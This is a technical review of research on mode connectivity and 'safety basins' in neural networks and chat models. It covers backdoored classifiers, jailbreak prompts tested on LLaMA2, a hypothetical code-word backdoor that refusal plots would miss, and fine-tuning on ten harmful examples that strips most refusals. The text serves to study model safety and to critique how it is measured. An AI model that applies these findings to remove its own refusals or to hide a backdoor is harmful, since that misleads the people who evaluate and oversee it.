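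The gap was also large on images unlike any the networks had seen. Fort and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how far their predicted probabilities diverged, where zero means that they all agree. The divergence was 0.384 among networks from five separate runs, 0.155 among five networks reached by random steps and 0.153 among five saved stages of one run.

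They then built a low-loss path between two separately trained networks. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but the predictions did not stay close to those of either network. The network they used was right on only 71% of test images, so its predictions could change a lot without changing its accuracy. With a network that was 99% accurate, predictions on ordinary test images could change much less, but predictions on unfamiliar images could still change a lot.

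Straight paths between closely related models show a milder version of this. *Flat oceans* (2026) copied partly trained digit classifiers and finished training each copy on the data in a different order. On the line between two copies, test loss and error stayed stable while the outputs varied more visibly.

A backdoor planted in two models can also fade along the path between them. A backdoored model works normally until its input contains a hidden trigger, then gives an answer the attacker chose. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) joined two backdoored image classifiers with a curve trained on a small set of clean images. Accuracy on clean images stayed good along much of the curve, while the backdoor weakened sharply a short way from either end. So a flaw shared by both ends of a path need not be present in the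 middle. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images also weakened the backdoor, in some tests about as much, so the clean data may matter more than the path.

Zhao and colleagues also used a curve to join a normally trained classifier to one trained to resist small malicious changes to its input images. The loss on unaltered images had no barrier along the curve, but the loss on maliciously altered images had one.

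Language models joined by a low-loss straight line can still behave in opposite ways. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. They generated text from models along the straight line between the two copies and scored it with a larger GPT-2. Perplexity and grammar stayed stable, but the text became steadily more positive from the negative end to the positive end. After the words "The movie was", the probability of favourable words rose along the whole line and that of unfavourable words fell. Moving past the positive end made the text more positive still.

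Their explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little from the pre-trained values θ₀. Over a short distance, a smooth measure of behaviour f(θ) is close to f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀), where ∇f is the gradient of f. This expression changes at a constant rate along any straight line. If the approximation holds, behaviour should change gradually along the line between two fine-tuned models that behave differently, however flat the loss is.

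### Text classifiers that fall into groups

A barrier between two models might be a sign that they work differently, even though a flat path doesn't show that behaviour is constant. The best-known evidence for this is in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which studied 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the initial weights of the final layer.

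All 100 models did about equally well on ordinary MNLI sentences. To find out how they reached their answers, Juneja and colleagues used a part of HANS in which the two sentences share their words but the second doesn't follow from the first. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that predicts that the second sentence follows whenever the words are shared gets all such pairs wrong.

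They took the five copies that did best on these pairs and the five that did worst. Straight lines between copies in the same set were mostly free of barriers in the MNLI loss, but lines between the two sets had large ones. They then measured the loss at every tenth of the way along the lines between all the copies and sorted the copies into groups.

The sorting used the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any segment of the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The barrier between the two ends is zero because the loss never rises above 0.5, but the convexity gap is 0.2 because the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4 between the two low points. The convexity gap tracked HANS accuracy better than the ordinary barrier did.

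Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis on QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and on CoLA, where it judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Each pair of figures below gives the average for the larger group, then for the smaller one:

| Task | Score used | Ordinary test data | Diagnostic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Accuracy | 84.4%; 83.9% | 30.1%; 9.6% |
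| QQP | F1 | 0.879; 0.872 | 0.436; 0.424 |
| CoLA | Matthews correlation | 0.601; 0.600 | 0.537; 0.576 |

The smaller MNLI group had 12 copies, and the best of them got about 16% of the HANS pairs right, roughly half the larger group's average. But the smaller group tended to do better on a different part of HANS, which tests whether a model is misled by shared phrases. The two groups therefore seem to use different shortcuts, and neither is simply better than the other.

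The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. On QQP, the ordinary test score separated the groups more cleanly than the diagnostic score did, so the groups may differ in overall quality rather than in method. On CoLA, the smaller group contained only one of the 48 models, so its better performance on unfamiliar sentences doesn't establish a pattern.

Belonging to the same group doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. HANS accuracy in the larger MNLI group had a standard deviation of 11 points, so copies scoring 19% and 41% would both be typical. Juneja and colleagues say that their groups account for only some of the low-scoring copies, so *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) overstates the match when it describes splitting the copies by HANS score as essentially equivalent to splitting them by connectivity.

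Behaviour also changed along the lines. Between two copies that relied on shared words, the HANS loss fell towards the middle, so some models in that region do better on HANS than the two that training found. Juneja and colleagues also joined copies from different groups by curves of nearly constant MNLI loss, but the HANS loss had peaks along them.

The groups may have formed early in training. On QQP, copies near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger group as training went on, but copies well inside either group moved further in. If this holds more widely, researchers could use connectivity partway through training to predict which shortcut a model will end up with.

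Two further tests weaken the evidence for a link between barriers and strategies. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pre-training, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's final layer before the rest, the convexity gaps shrank a lot but the spread of HANS scores shifted only slightly. Plain distance between the weights also sorted the MNLI copies well, so measuring barriers may add little to measuring distance, which is much simpler.

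### Images with a planted cue

Juneja and colleagues had to infer their models' shortcuts from test scores, whereas Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) built the shortcut into the data in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. In one of their three datasets, they added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, in a position that depended on the object's class. A network can then learn to classify the images by the box's position and ignore the object.

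"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" calls two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' loss unaffected. It tests this on images with an added box by removing the box, moving it to a random place, or keeping it and swapping the image behind it.

"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" compared two ResNet-18s, one trained on images with added boxes as a cue to the class and one trained on images without them. It found a quadratic curve of low loss between the two models, but no low-loss straight line, even after reordering the units. The paper also states that with enough extra weights, a continuous low-loss path always exists between models that use entirely different cues. A curved low-loss path is therefore no evidence that two models work alike.

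Lubana and colleagues propose that two models must rely on different mechanisms if no straight path of low loss joins them, even after accounting for symmetries such as the order of units. They present this as demonstrated in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they call it a conjecture and establish it only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data. They don't claim the converse, that models relying on different mechanisms can't be joined this way, and the cow and camel classifiers are a counterexample to it.

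Their main evidence comes from taking networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuning them on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the loss on images with boxes stayed flat along the straight line from the old weights to the new, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. This fits the conjecture, but a larger learning rate also moves the weights farther and gives the network more chance to replace what it had learned, which could explain both the barrier and the new behaviour.

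### Building a barrier on purpose

Lubana and colleagues next tried to change what a network relies on by creating a barrier. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, minimizes the sum of three terms:

1. The usual loss on a small set of clean images.
2. The distance between 1 and the loss on images with the cue, measured at a random point on the line back to the original network. This pushes the loss on the line up to about 1.
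3. The distance between the network's average internal response to each class with the cue and without it.

They used 2,500 clean images and compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and two other techniques. A network that ignores the box should score the same in the first three columns of results and no better than chance in the last, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100. The share in the first column is the proportion of the original training images that had a box:

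| Data and share with a box | Fine-tuning | No box | Box | Box moved at random | Image swapped, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% | Ordinary | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | Ordinary | 44.4% | 99.2% | 12.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | Connectivity-based | 42.7% | 65.0% | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | Ordinary | 25.2% | 79.2% | 9.8% | 57.9% |
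| CIFAR-100, 90% | Connectivity-based | 28.5% | 72.9% | 23.2% | 46.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the method removed almost all reliance on the box. On CIFAR-100, the network still used the box, and relied on it heavily when 90% of the original training images had one. Ordinary fine-tuning is more worrying because a test on clean CIFAR-10 images alone would have made it look slightly better than the new method, even though the network still named the class indicated by the box on 83% of swapped images.

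Lubana and colleagues take the method's success as support for their conjecture. But the third term directly trains the network to respond the same way with and without the box, so the success doesn't show that the barrier was responsible. They report that leaving out either of the last two terms made the results worse. This suggests that the barrier helps, but it doesn't show that a barrier between two ordinary models is a sign of different mechanisms.

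### Barriers between models that agree

A loss barrier on the straight line between two models' unaligned weights is weak evidence that the models behave differently, because it can come from the order of their units alone. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers to distinguish elliptic curves (a kind of cubic equation) with finitely many rational solutions from those with infinitely many. None of the 1,225 pairs of models was linearly connected. Accuracy at the worst point on the line averaged about 44%, yet every pair agreed on more than 98.8% of test cases.

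Much of that agreement follows from the models' accuracy. Each was wrong on about 0.9% of cases, so two of them could disagree on at most 1.8%. They disagreed on 0.8% on average, so they shared many of their errors. The models' internals are better evidence of similarity. All 50 attended most to inputs at prime-numbered positions, and a simple readout from any of them could recover a quantity that number theorists use for the same task. Konda analysed individual units in detail in only one model, so the others may differ in the finer steps.

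Konda didn't match the units before measuring, so this doesn't refute the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues, which allows for symmetries. But it makes the conjecture hard to apply, since someone has to decide when the search for a match is good enough. Theus and colleagues point out that, for transformers, allowing for symmetries beyond reordering can shrink a barrier further or even remove it. Someone who stops at reordering could therefore wrongly conclude that two models work differently.

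*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that the model made by merging two networks steadily improved as the networks got wider, until it matched the originals without any reordering of their neurons. Whether there is a barrier can therefore depend on width, even when the task and training method stay the same.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* aligned language models and also bent the path between them, which reduced the loss barrier on book text to about 0.05, from the roughly 0.4 that Theus and colleagues had reached. This is good evidence that a low-loss path joins the models, but it isn't evidence that they work alike, because bent paths also join models that use different cues.

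Matching units is less of a problem for fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model, because their units start in the same order. Juneja and colleagues ran the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues on their BERT copies and found no better order than the existing one. They note that a better order might exist, but their barriers are much less likely than Konda's to be caused by shuffled units.

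The evidence that loss barriers indicate different mechanisms comes mainly from one text task, with partial support from two others, and from three image datasets with artificial cues. It is strongest for models that share a starting point.

### Connectivity as a matter of degree

Later work supports a weaker claim, that models with lower barriers between them tend to be more alike. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights, each on a different part of the data. Linearly connected copies made the same mistakes more often than copies with a barrier between them. But in some cases with small barriers, accuracy still dropped by up to 15% along the line between the copies. Deep networks with very similar weights could also have a barrier between them,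 while some simple networks with nearly perpendicular weight vectors had none.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found the same tendency in BERT. Among copies fine-tuned on two language tasks, pairs with higher barriers had less similar internal representations, and the same was true of vision models. The paper interprets this as a sign of functional differences. But networks can represent inputs differently and still give the same answers, so comparing their outputs would be a more direct test.

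### Mixing language models

Some researchers now mix the weights of two language models because behaviour changes along the line between them. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) mixes a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly, both fine-tuned from the same base model, and uses the mixtures to generate training data for smaller models. Choosing a particular mixture would be pointless if all the models on the line behaved alike.

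*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixes the same two kinds of model and argues from linear mode connectivity that the mixtures will work properly. Shared pre-training makes that plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Juneja and colleagues' BERT copies all came from the same pre-trained weights, and many pairs still had barriers between them.

In *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), the loss and the accuracy of generated answers changed smoothly as the weights moved from small base models to their further-trained versions. The shape of the loss curve depended on whether the test text contained long reasoning, because each kind of model has a lower loss on its own kind of text. A single loss curve is therefore a poor summary of how a mixture of the two models behaves.

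Low barriers don't guarantee a good merged model either. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) merged copies of a language model that had been fine-tuned separately with low-rank adapters. The barrier between two copies grew with training but stayed below 0.35, even when they had heavily overfitted. The paper concludes that the copies remained in one basin, and that the quality of the merged model depended on how well the merging method suppressed the noise each copy had picked up in training.

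## Plots of refusal around a language model's weights

The loss measures a model's behaviour only indirectly, so Peng and colleagues plotted the attack success rate instead. They found a region around the weights of chat models trained to refuse harmful requests where random changes to the weights barely affect how often the model refuses. They called this region a safety basin.

### A flat floor with steep sides

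They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2, LLaMA2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and LLaMA3-8B-instruct. For each model, they drew a random direction, scaled it layer by layer and took 20 steps along it, from a = −0.5 to a = 0.5. At a = 0.1, every layer has moved by a tenth of its length. They also plotted planes, with 20 steps on each axis.

At each point, the altered model responded to the first 80 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. It always chose the most likely next token, without random sampling. A program searched each response for typical refusal phrases and counted every response without one as a successful attack.

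With their original weights, the models refused nearly all of the 520 requests. LLaMA2 failed to refuse one and Vicuna 13. As the weights moved away from their original values, each model's attack success rate stayed low over a flat region and then rose sharply. The region's width and depth differed between models. Neighbouring points were 0.05 apart, so a rise that looks vertical could be spread over a distance of up to 0.05.

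Peng and colleagues repeated the plots, replacing the phrase search with Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to classify answers as safe or unsafe. They also tried a second set of requests, based on 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. The basin appeared each time, so it isn't an artefact of one list of phrases.

They also printed some of LLaMA2's answers at five points along one direction:

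| a | Request for a tutorial on making and spreading viruses | Simple arithmetic question |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Complies | Correct answer |
| 0 | Refuses | Correct answer |
| 0.25 | Refuses | Complains that the question is unclear |
| 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

At a = −0.25, the model no longer gave this refusal but could still do the sum. At a = 0.25, it still refused but could not do the sum. At both ends it produced gibberish, which the program counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. The high attack success rate at the edges of the plot therefore overstates the danger. The rate is more believable nearer the centre, because the model's text on 80 ordinary prompts stayed fluent (as measured by perplexity) for a between about −0.4 and 0.4.

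### Mistaking other answers for refusals

The phrase search can also make a model look safer than it is. Peng and colleagues plotted the straight line from the base model LLaMA2-7B, which has had no safety training, to LLaMA2-7B-chat. Because the two models expect different input formats, the researchers made one plot with plain text and another with the chat format. In both, the chat model was much safer than the base model. But with the chat format, the base model's attack success rate was below 100%, because the model sometimes repeated its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's request, and the phrase search counted the repeated text as a refusal.

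With the chat format, the curve was flat near the chat model. Peng and colleagues had thought the curve might have a sharp corner there, because a little fine-tuning can destroy a model's refusals. The flat stretch surprised them and led them to try random directions.

*KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a test set of harmful requests in Kazakh, warns that its own phrase search can miss polite or indirect refusals and doesn't check whether an answer that complies is harmful. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a language model as the judge instead. The judge first sets aside answers that make no sense, and it counts an opening such as "Sure, here is" as a success for the attacker only if harmful content follows. On the plots of LLaMA2, such a judge would put the gibberish at a = ±0.5 in a separate category.

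Even a judge that identifies harmful answers perfectly would give the top safety score to a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, so a useless model can sit in a deep basin.

### The VISAGE score

To compare models, Peng and colleagues condensed each plot into a score called VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". If S(a) is the attack success rate in percent, then

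VISAGE = average of 100 − S(a) for a between −0.5 and 0.5, over the points where S(a) < 100

They averaged this over three random directions, which on LLaMA2 gave nearly the same average as eight. LLaMA2 scored 85.3 and Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 scored 82.0. LLaMA3, which has no system prompt of its own, scored 90.4 with LLaMA2's system prompt. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.3 in one of their tables and 77.4 in another. They don't explain this difference, which is larger than the gap between LLaMA2 and Mistral. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses 100 directions, which should give steadier scores.

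Taken literally, the condition S(a) < 100 has odd effects. Suppose model A refuses everything up to a distance of 0.1 and nothing beyond it, while model B refuses 80% of requests up to 0.4 and nothing beyond. The formula drops all the points where every attack succeeds, so A scores 100 and B scores 80, although B's basin is four times as wide. Now suppose that A also refuses one of the 80 requests everywhere outside its basin. The attack success rate at those points is then 98.75%, so the formula includes them, and A's score falls from 100 to 21 even though the model refuses more requests.

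Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave measures of width to future work. But *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* takes a higher score to mean a larger basin, which doesn't follow from the formula. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), which uses VISAGE to compare fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B, also takes a higher score to mean that a model stays safe under a wider range of changes. Looking at the curves themselves is safer than inferring width from the score. Whether the score predicts the effects of fine-tuning is a separate question.

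The score also depends on the system prompt. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scored 74.1 with its default prompt, 20.8 with none and 86.2 with a prompt optimized for safety. The weights at the centre were the same in all three cases, so a safety basin is a property of the model and its system prompt together. Without a system prompt, the attack success rate had a local peak at Vicuna's original weights, so small changes to the weights in either direction made the model safer.

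Peng and colleagues conclude that LLaMA2's system prompt improves safety in every model, but their scores don't support this. The prompt lowered the score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 from 82.0 to 73.7, and that of Vicuna-7B-v1.3 from 82.0 to 80.2.

### How a smooth drift becomes a step

A sudden jump in the attack success rate doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. Suppose that a model's reply depends on one choice, whether to open with a refusal or with "Sure". Let the margin z be the score the model gives the refusal minus the score it gives "Sure". If these are the only options, the probability of refusing is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose also that the margin starts at 4.2 and falls steadily as the weights move, so that z = 4.2 − 10a:

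| a | Margin | Probability of refusing | Most likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 99% | Refusal |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 96% | Refusal |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 90% | Refusal |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 77% | Refusal |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 55% | Refusal |
| 0.45 | −0.3 | 43% | Compliance |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 31% | Compliance |

The probability of refusal falls smoothly, but a model that always picks the most likely reply refuses every time until a = 0.42 and never after that. If the margins for all 80 requests start between 4.1 and 4.4, every reply switches from refusal to compliance at some a between 0.41 and 0.44. On a grid with steps of 0.05, the attack success rate then jumps from 0 to 100% in a single step.

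The basin depends on the margins as well as the threshold. A flat floor with steep sides appears when all 80 margins start high and close together, which is plausible for blunt harmful requests because safety training teaches a model to refuse them firmly. If the margins were spread evenly between 0 and 5, the replies would flip one after another, and the attack success rate would climb in a straight line from the centre.

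### Basins for mathematics and code

Peng and colleagues thought the basin was specific to safety. They tested LLaMA2-7B-chat along one random direction on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The scores changed gradually, with no flat region followed by a sharp drop. The algebra score had another peak at a = 0.2, and the US foreign policy score was slightly higher at 0.15 than at the original weights, so their summary that performance peaks at the original weights and then declines is too simple.

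Chen, Wei and colleagues found basins for other abilities too. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B-2410 on MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for coding and AdvBench for safety. They used plain Gaussian directions, so their α is the standard deviation of the change to each weight. Peng and colleagues' a is instead a fraction of each layer's length. If a layer's weights are typically about 0.02 in size, an α of 0.001 corresponds to an a of 0.05.

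For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 1 up to α = 0.001, and the scores for mathematics and general knowledge stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to 0.0015. Chen and colleagues say that scores inside the basins are "literally unchanged", but the coding score fits this description less well. It fell gradually from 0.88 at the centre to 0.86 at 0.0015, 0.80 at 0.003 and 0.74 at 0.004, then sharply to 0.11 at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006.

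Basin size also varied between models. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the one for general knowledge, but in Mistral it was much narrower. Three models that accept images as well as text also had basins. In each of them, the basin for reading text in images was the widest, and the basins for safety and harder visual reasoning were narrower.

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement over capabilities to the choice of score. They marked each generated answer right or wrong, and say that Peng and colleagues used scores based on likelihood, which change smoothly. Chen and colleagues' own likelihood measurements also change smoothly. In a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, the loss on web text was 3.05 at the centre, 3.13 at α = 0.01, 3.68 at 0.02, 6.08 at 0.03 and 7.41 at 0.035. The curve steepens, but it has no clear edge where the basin ends.

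This explanation may be incomplete. MMLU is usually scored by taking the answer option with the highest probability, so each question is still either right or wrong. If Peng and colleagues scored it that way, the gradual change could come from wide variation in how sure the model is of its answers. They also used an older model and scaled their directions differently. Either way, their three curves don't show that basins are unique to safety.

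### Different words, same answer

If thresholding can produce a basin, the flat floor might mean only that the changes to the weights were too small to alter any token. Chen and colleagues reply that the wording does change inside the basin. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a strategy to hack into a government database, then put the same request to nine randomly perturbed copies. Every copy always chose the most likely token, so any difference in wording came from the weights. All the copies refused, but one did so briefly, another listed more of the activities it wouldn't help with, and a third offered advice on cybersecurity instead.

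This shows that tokens do change inside the basin. It doesn't rule out thresholding at the most important choice, whether to refuse, because the original answer and all five printed answers from perturbed copies begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with" and diverge only after that. A stronger test would use mathematics problems where the copies reason differently from the first line and still reach the same answer.

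Dufour and colleagues measured how well a simple drift in token scores explains such flips. They perturbed OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and recorded where its most likely token changed on an arithmetic game. They then predicted these flips by assuming that each token's score changes in proportion to the size of the perturbation, as the margin does in the example above. The predictions reproduced 90% of the flips at a noise scale of 0.001, 76% at 0.002, 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. If Qwen2.5-7B behaves similarly, a steady drift plus a threshold describes the floor of its basin well, but something more complicated happens near the cliff.

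The floor of a basin isn't equally flat for every task. Gan and Isola added noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models at a scale of 0.001, which is within the basins that Chen and colleagues report for the 7-billion-weight version. Some perturbed copies did better than the original on reasoning tasks and others did worse. A refusal score of 100% can't rise, so it can look flat where other scores would vary.

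Some of these gains came from fixing the format of correct answers, so a change in score may reflect formatting more than ability. Gan and Isola broke down the gain from letting 50 selected copies of Qwen2.5-3B vote on GSM8K answers. On 19% of the questions, the original model had the right answer in a format that the grading program rejected, and the vote fixed only the format. On another 12%, the vote corrected a wrong answer.

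### How many directions keep the score

Each curve from Chen and colleagues follows a single random direction. They use 100,000 samples instead to support their claim that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score exactly unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. From these samples they calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the smallest true share of directions compatible with the observed count at 99% confidence.

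With so many samples, the bound is very close to the observed share. If 90,300 of the 100,000 directions had passed, the bound would be just above 90%, and if all had passed, it would be 99.995%. A bound of "over 90%" therefore suggests that a noticeable minority of the directions, perhaps nearly a tenth, did change the score.

It is less clear which distance the result applies to, because the paper gives several scales for the same model and the same safety test:

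| Noise scale | Reported result for Qwen2.5-7B's safety score |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | Still 1 along one direction |
| 0.003 | Averages at least 0.9 over random directions (main text) |
| 0.01 | Exactly unchanged in over 90% of directions |
| 0.02 | Exactly unchanged in over 65% of directions |
| 0.03 | Averages above 0.9 over random directions (appendix) |

These figures are hard to reconcile. At 0.006, the model could no longer solve any coding problems, yet at 0.01 it supposedly wrote the fluent refusals described above, and at 0.03 it still passed the safety test. The simplest explanation is that the three larger scales are ten times too big and should be 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. Those values would agree with the rest of the table and with the appendix, which gives a range of 0 to 0.003 for the test of exact flatness. This is a guess. Until someone confirms it, the 90% figure is better evidence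 that random directions resemble each other than of how far the basin extends.

A result at one noise scale also covers only one distance from the model. For 7 billion weights, Gaussian noise of scale σ has a length of about 84,000σ, which typically varies by less than σ. The samples therefore all lie in a thin shell around the model and give no direct evidence about points nearer or farther away.

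If the scale is 0.001, the result supports the claim that most random changes of that size leave Qwen2.5-7B refusing as many AdvBench requests as before. The result doesn't cover deliberately chosen directions. *AsFT* (2025), for example, reports that the safe range is much shorter along a harmful direction than along the direction of alignment training.

### Larger and newer models

Basins seem to widen as models grow. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in LLaMA2-13B-chat than in the 7-billion-weight version. Chen and colleagues plotted six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The smallest had smooth curves with hardly any basin, and the largest had basins nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-weight model.

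Bigger models may simply be more certain of their answers. In the example with margins, raising the starting margin from 4.2 to 8.4 would double the width of the basin without making the model less sensitive to changes in its weights. The widths of the Qwen basins are also measured in unscaled noise, so they depend on the size of each model's weights. Plotting the margins themselves, with the noise scaled to the weights, would help separate these explanations.

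The effect of longer training is less consistent. Chen and colleagues saw the basin of their small GPT-2 model widen throughout pre-training, but in the study of overtrained language models, noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer a model had trained. Chen and colleagues also widened the basin on purpose by adding noise to the GPT-2 model's weights at every training step. This lowered its loss under noise of scale 0.035 from 7.41 to 3.52, but slightly raised its loss without noise, from 3.05 to 3.11.

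There appears to be no published refusal plot for a model released in 2026. The closest work on recent models, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), studied 18 language models, including Qwen3.6-27B, and offers an explanation for why random perturbations can improve task scores. It tested knowledge, reasoning and behaviours such as answering in a given language or persona, but not refusal. The trend with size suggests that the latest models have wide safety basins, but nobody seems to have checked. Many of them also reason at length before answering, so whether they refuse may not depend on the first few words the way it seems to in older models.

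### Requests outside the test set

Every point on a refusal plot uses the same requests. A 20-by-20 grid with 80 requests per point requires 32,000 answers, but it still covers only 80 requests. If a model refuses all 80, and they are a random sample from a larger collection, we can be 95% confident that it would refuse more than 96.3% of that collection. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of request.

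Peng and colleagues tested LLaMA2 with six jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. All six were known to work on LLaMA2, and four succeeded in their tests, an attack success rate of 67%. With the same weights, the model refused all but one of 520 plain requests. Some slightly perturbed copies were much safer against the jailbreaks, so for these prompts the original model was not at the bottom of a basin.

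The attackers had developed these prompts against the original model, so it isn't surprising that small changes to the weights could break them. Peng and colleagues suggest a simple defence, perturbing the model before it answers, but add that attackers could respond by designing prompts that work on the original and several perturbed copies at once. With only six prompts, a different result on one of them moves the curve by 17 percentage points.

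A backdoor is harder to find than a jailbreak because researchers don't know what to test. Suppose someone trains a model to refuse every harmful request unless it contains a secret code word. None of the 80 test requests contains the word, so the attack success rate at the centre is zero, and the plot can look exactly like that of a model without a backdoor. More directions, finer steps or a better judge wouldn't reveal the difference. The backdoor would show up only if someone happened to include the code word in a test request, and then it would be visible at the centre, where the weights are unperturbed.

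## Whether a safety basin predicts what fine-tuning will do

Fine-tuning can make a chat model comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse. A refusal plot would be especially useful if we could use it to predict this, and Peng and colleagues argue that we can. They say that VISAGE measures the risk before fine-tuning, and that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it inside its safety basin.

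### A score checked on two models

To test VISAGE, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, passing through the examples five times. LLaMA2 had the higher VISAGE score, at 85.3 against 73.3 or 77.4 for Vicuna. These are the attack success rates on the full set of 520 requests:

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
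|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score was safer in every column, as predicted. But with only two models, a meaningless score would have ranked them correctly half the time. The three fine-tuned columns compare the same two models, so they add little evidence. Peng and colleagues had scores for four models. If they had fine-tuned all four, a meaningless score would have had only a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them correctly.

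The differences are also small. After ten examples, LLaMA2 complied with about 21 fewer requests than Vicuna, and after 100 examples with about seven fewer. A different set of ten training examples might have changed the results by that much. The attack success rates before fine-tuning rank the models in the same order, and they take much less compute to measure than a whole plot. Ten harmful examples removed most refusals in both models, and neither model's VISAGE score indicated that this would happen.

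### Staying inside the basin

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on the 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones. The attack success rate was then 0.2% for LLaMA2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. For LLaMA2, they plotted a plane through the original model and the two fine-tuned versions. They concluded that the harmful data had moved the model out of the basin and that adding safe examples had kept it inside.

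But any plane through those three models must show one fine-tuned model as unsafe and the other as safe, because that is how they scored. If "inside the basin" means "at a point where the model refuses", the claim that models inside the basin stay safe is true by definition. To make it a prediction, researchers would have to measure the basin along random directions, then check whether fine-tuned models within that distance still refuse.

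Distance may not explain the difference between the two runs. The mixed run made ten passes through 200 examples, so it processed four times as many examples as the harmful run. It may well have moved farther from the original weights and still ended up safe, because the safe examples changed the direction in which it moved.

### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of direction in Qwen2.5-7B, scaling each to the same length. Random directions gave flat-floored basins. Along the worst-case direction, which they found by optimization, every capability collapsed at the first step.

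Such a large difference is to be expected with so many weights. Suppose a tiny change to any one of 7 billion weights shifts the model's preference for refusing by the same small amount, up or down. If the changes are random, most of their effects cancel, and the total shift is typically about 84,000 times that amount. If every change pushes towards compliance, the total is 7 billion times that amount, even though the weights have moved the same distance.

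The fine-tuning directions gave results between these extremes, depending on the data:

- Towards Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official later version of the same model, the plot looked much like a random one.
- Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, gave a narrower and steeper basin.
- Ten steps of training on harmful requests from AdvBench gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly, while general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

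Chen and colleagues call only the first of these "benign", by which they mean training on data similar to the original training data. Most papers would also call the Alpaca run benign, because its data contain nothing harmful. Chen and colleagues' claim that benign fine-tuning preserves safety therefore does not cover runs like Alpaca.

### How far fine-tuning moves a model

They also measured how far several kinds of training moved the weights. They put the radius of the safety basin at about 251, which is the length of random noise with a scale of 0.003 across 7 billion weights.

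| Starting model | Fine-tuned or related model | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its base model | 26.0 |
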